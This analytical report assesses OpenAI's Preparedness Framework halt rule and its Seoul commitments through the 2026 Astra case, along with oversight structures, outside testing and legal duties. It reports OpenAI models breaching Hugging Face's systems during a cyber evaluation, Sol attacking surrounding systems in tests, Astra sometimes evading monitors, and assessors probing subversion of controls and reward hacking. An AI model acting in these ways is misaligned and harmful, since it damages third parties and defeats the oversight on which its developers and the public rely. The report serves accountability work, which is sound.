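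A shared limit would ease the problem that all these clauses try to address. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

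### Astra and the halt rule

OpenAI's halt rule faced its first real test in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several people who thought these models might already have reached the Critical threshold.

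Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed that rating and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before going further. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading. He conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because a Critical model must find exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether these qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High.

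On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a different model that was not involved in the incident. The company tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

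OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, but some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and could go ahead. OpenAI later dated the two-week pause to the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, so the pause was not simply a response to Astra's possible rating.

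On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was Critical. Without expert guidance, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks on both. OpenAI could perhaps have argued for a lower rating, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose the stricter rating but released the model on 3 September, initially limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

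OpenAI argues that it strengthened safeguards enough to continue work on Astra and then release it. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring requires roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

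This was a serious slowdown, but not the halt the framework describes. OpenAI promised to halt "further development", with no exception for work that meets interim controls, yet it continued developing Astra in August. It could reply that the rule applied only from 1 September, when it confirmed the rating, and that the new safeguards existed by then. But on that reading, a company could delay a halt by delaying confirmation of the rating. OpenAI also says that models it forecasts will reach Critical already need additional safeguards during development.

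A better defence is that OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard when it announced its new controls on 7 August. The rule requires only that OpenAI specify the standard before resuming, so a halt could in principle end almost as soon as it began. OpenAI would still be separately required to have sufficient safeguards during development, which may be why it paused the work that did not meet that requirement. But OpenAI did not call the August controls a Critical standard or say that they satisfied the halt rule.

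OpenAI appears never to have published such a standard. It had expected to update the framework before Astra reached Critical, but did not. Its 1 September announcement gives two goals: to prevent malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks, and to quickly contain harmful actions by the model itself. The system card lists the measures OpenAI took and summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which contains further details that might help attackers.

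A list of measures is a standard only if it also specifies how well they must work. The gap matters because OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors in tests that instructed it to try. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard, so keeping it private would not be a breach. But outsiders cannot check that the standard existed before development continued, and on the public record OpenAI did not follow the halt rule as written.

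Neither of the other policies would have required more. Google DeepMind's would have allowed training to continue if the weights were secure, and Anthropic's has no cyber threshold.

Astra also helps explain why OpenAI is rewriting its framework. Most of the duties at High apply just before release, while that summer's dangers arose during training and testing. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and wants stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. The revised framework is meant to combine these safeguards across training and deployment. Axios reports that most of the current document dates from 2023, when Critical was still a distant prospect. OpenAI has not said whether the new version will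 define a Critical standard, or whether work on a model may continue while the company cannot rule out that level.

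## Checking OpenAI against the Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, OpenAI also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising governments that in the extreme it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within limits. The pledge is voluntary and doesn't specify who judges whether a company has kept it.

The UK government published the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May 2024 and last updated it on 7 February 2025 to add signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea,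 and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. All sixteen promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Many signatories missed the deadline by a long way. METR's late-2025 list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes frameworks from only twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

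OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, five months before the Seoul pledge, and that version was still in force when the deadline passed. Version 2 came out two months after the Paris summit. OpenAI does not mention the Seoul commitments in it, so readers have to match the framework to the pledge themselves.

### The eight commitments

The verdicts in this table take account of both OpenAI's written rules and its conduct up to November 2026.

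| Seoul commitment | OpenAI's framework | What OpenAI has done | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I. Assess risks** before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Tests every covered model before release, and earlier if forecasts suggest a severe risk during development | Tests its models and brings in outside testers, but underestimated a model that attacked Hugging Face | Partly met |
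| **II. Set thresholds** for intolerable risk, explain them and take advice on them | Defines High and Critical levels in three areas and gives its criteria for choosing those areas | Has applied both levels to real models | Met |
| **III. Explain how mitigations will work**, including security for model weights | Describes safeguards and security controls for High, but not for Critical | Listed its measures for Astra without publishing a Critical standard | Partly met |
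| **IV. Set out what happens at a threshold**, and stop if mitigations cannot keep the risk below it | Bars release at High without sufficient safeguards; halts development at Critical | Continued some Astra development under new controls | Disputed |
| **V. Keep improving** risk assessment and mitigations | Reviews the framework at least once a year and studies five further risk areas | Expanded monitoring and drafted guidelines for safer training, but did not update the framework before Astra reached Critical | Met |
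| **VI. Keep commitments I to V**, with clear roles and enough resources | Gives roles to an advisory group, the chief executive and the board | Faces complaints that it broke its own rules, and a dispute over its Preparedness team | Disputed |
| **VII. Be open with the public**, and share more with trusted bodies | Publishes test results and its reasoning for major releases, with redactions | Publishes system cards, but only a summary of Astra's Safeguards Report | Partly met |
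| **VIII. Explain what part outsiders play** in judging the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | Provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks it is warranted | Uses outside testers and embedded assessors, but has announced no outside check on adherence | Partly met |

OpenAI does best on thresholds. Under the pledge, companies may define them by capability, as OpenAI does, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. The argument in July 2026 over whether OpenAI's models had found exploits "of all severity levels" suggests that the wording of its Critical cyber threshold makes this hard to assess. OpenAI still seems to meet the commitment as a whole, since the flaw is in only one threshold.

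OpenAI does less well on risk assessment because of the Hugging Face incident. It was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Signatories promised to assess risks during training only "as appropriate", which leaves room for judgement. But OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills, which was clearly an appropriate time to assess its risks.

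Commitment IV is easier to satisfy than OpenAI's own halt rule. A signatory may continue if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold, and OpenAI judged its new controls for Astra good enough. OpenAI can therefore claim to have kept this part of the pledge even though, on the public record, it did not follow the halt rule as written. A critic could answer that signatories also pledged to set out the processes they "intend to follow", which means little if they then do something else.

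OpenAI has continued to invest in better methods, as commitment V requires. After the summer's incidents, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. In November, OpenAI outlined in *Managing frontier AI risk* its safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from sandboxes during research to protections against misuse after release.

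Anthropic has a bigger problem with commitment IV than OpenAI does because in February 2026 it gave up its general promise to pause. Signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did, but that clause covers changes in how a company meets the commitments and is hard to read as permission to drop one. Google falls between the two because its policy sets conditions for acceptable risk but does not explicitly require stopping.

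Google's problem has been transparency. In August 2025, sixty UK lawmakers accused it of breaking the Seoul pledge over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released that March, weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The pledge sets no deadline for such reports, which gave Google a technical defence, but a safety report published weeks after a model's release does little for the people already using it.

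### Who decides

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to release a model and can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but leadership appoints its members and chair, usually for a year at a time. Leadership may also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

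The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The board does not have to approve a release in advance, so it may find out about a bad decision too late. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations, which OpenAI promises to investigate.

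The board may have more responsibility than the framework suggests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, notes that state attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI on safety and security decisions when it restructured. The group describes these decisions as the one narrow area where the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI kept total control. It concludes that the nonprofit is ultimately accountable for how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident.

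Anthropic sends a decision above its chief executive in at least one case, when it judges the industry's risk to be high but is considering continuing largely because of its competitors. Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy left its response plans to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council. None of the three companies gives an outside body a veto over releases.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

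In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the newspaper said that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and that nobody appeared to have lost their job.

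OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI and the newspaper describe mostly the same arrangement and disagree mainly about whether it still counts as a team.

Version 2 of the framework does not require a Preparedness team, so OpenAI would not have broken its own rules by closing one. The Seoul pledge does require sufficient resources and clear responsibilities, but a company can provide both without a separate team. OpenAI has not said how many staff do preparedness work or whether the number has fallen. Coordination is the more serious worry. An escaped model with strong hacking skills is a problem for both cybersecurity and alignment, and Constantin argues that no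 single team now has a full view of the risks. Jain presumably does, since all three leaders report to Jain.

### Outside testers

OpenAI's written promises about outside testing are conditional. It will work with third parties to evaluate a model if it thinks the model warrants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible". It will let third parties stress-test safeguards on similar terms. Its Safety Advisory Group may seek independent expert opinions but does not have to.

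In practice, OpenAI has used outside testers fairly often. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model. These testers received early versions and final release candidates. OpenAI describes such assessments in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) as protection against its own blind spots.

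The testers are not fully independent, though. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual guardrails. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

### Embedded assessors

Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have begun inviting outsiders to work inside them. Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators, and in September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

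OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitors again.
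- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team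 must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and the programme itself in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

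Transluce and Apollo can publish their findings, with some restrictions. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both organisations may tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

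The most important restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although much of the danger in the summer of 2026 came from unreleased models. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which has power over OpenAI's management, will get the unredacted findings, but the public will not.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. It recommends that assessments cover the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. OpenAI's pilot covers monitoring and alignment, and Transluce can take its concerns to the board committee. But the pilot lasts only six weeks instead of running continuously, and none of the four organisations focuses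 mainly on security controls.

None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows the Preparedness Framework, either. In commitment VIII, OpenAI promised to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing its adherence. It could keep that promise by saying they aren't involved. An outside audit would be much more useful, given the arguments over GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra.

Anthropic is ahead on outside review. It lets METR review its Risk Reports, and its policy requires review by a qualified outside party once a model crosses the AI-research threshold. In November, METR found that Anthropic's August 2026 report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. However, Anthropic can redact what METR publishes, and did so heavily that month.

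Less is public about Google, but outsiders have had some access there too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said that no redactions mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

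### Independent grades

Independent graders have been much harsher than METR's count of common elements, in which all three companies got full marks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies and found that a company could reach 54 percent, three times the median score, by adopting every leading practice its peers already use. This implies a median of about 18 percent.

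The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since even the best current practices combined would score only slightly above 50%. It is harder to dismiss the study's main criticism, which is that the commitments are so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. OpenAI's policy has not changed since the study appeared, but Anthropic and Google have both replaced theirs.

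Coggins and colleagues criticize OpenAI in a 2025 paper titled *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. The title is true in the sense that the chief executive makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. But the framework does have some effect. When OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it paused some of its work and added a great deal of monitoring, and it would probably have done less if it ignored its own policy.

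### Which promises are now legal duties

A company that breaks the Seoul pledge risks only embarrassment, but California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of the same promises legally binding. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which covers much of commitments II, III and VI. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part, requirements similar to commitments VII and VIII. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

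California holds companies to what they have written, but does not tell them where to put their thresholds or when to stop. This creates an awkward incentive to write vague rules, because it is easier to catch a company breaking a strict and specific one.

The EU goes further on commitment IV. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must report to the EU's AI Office and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. Every signatory must also assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

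The Preparedness Framework does not cover all four risks on that list. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, which also has no threshold for loss of control. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, covers all four.

Having two documents may give OpenAI another advantage. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applies only the "relevant parts" of its approach to regulatory obligations. If California treats the new document as the framework OpenAI must follow, the company's extra promises may be harder to enforce, and regulators could be unable to enforce the strictest one, the halt rule. OpenAI does not give this as a reason for having two documents, and Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal documents.
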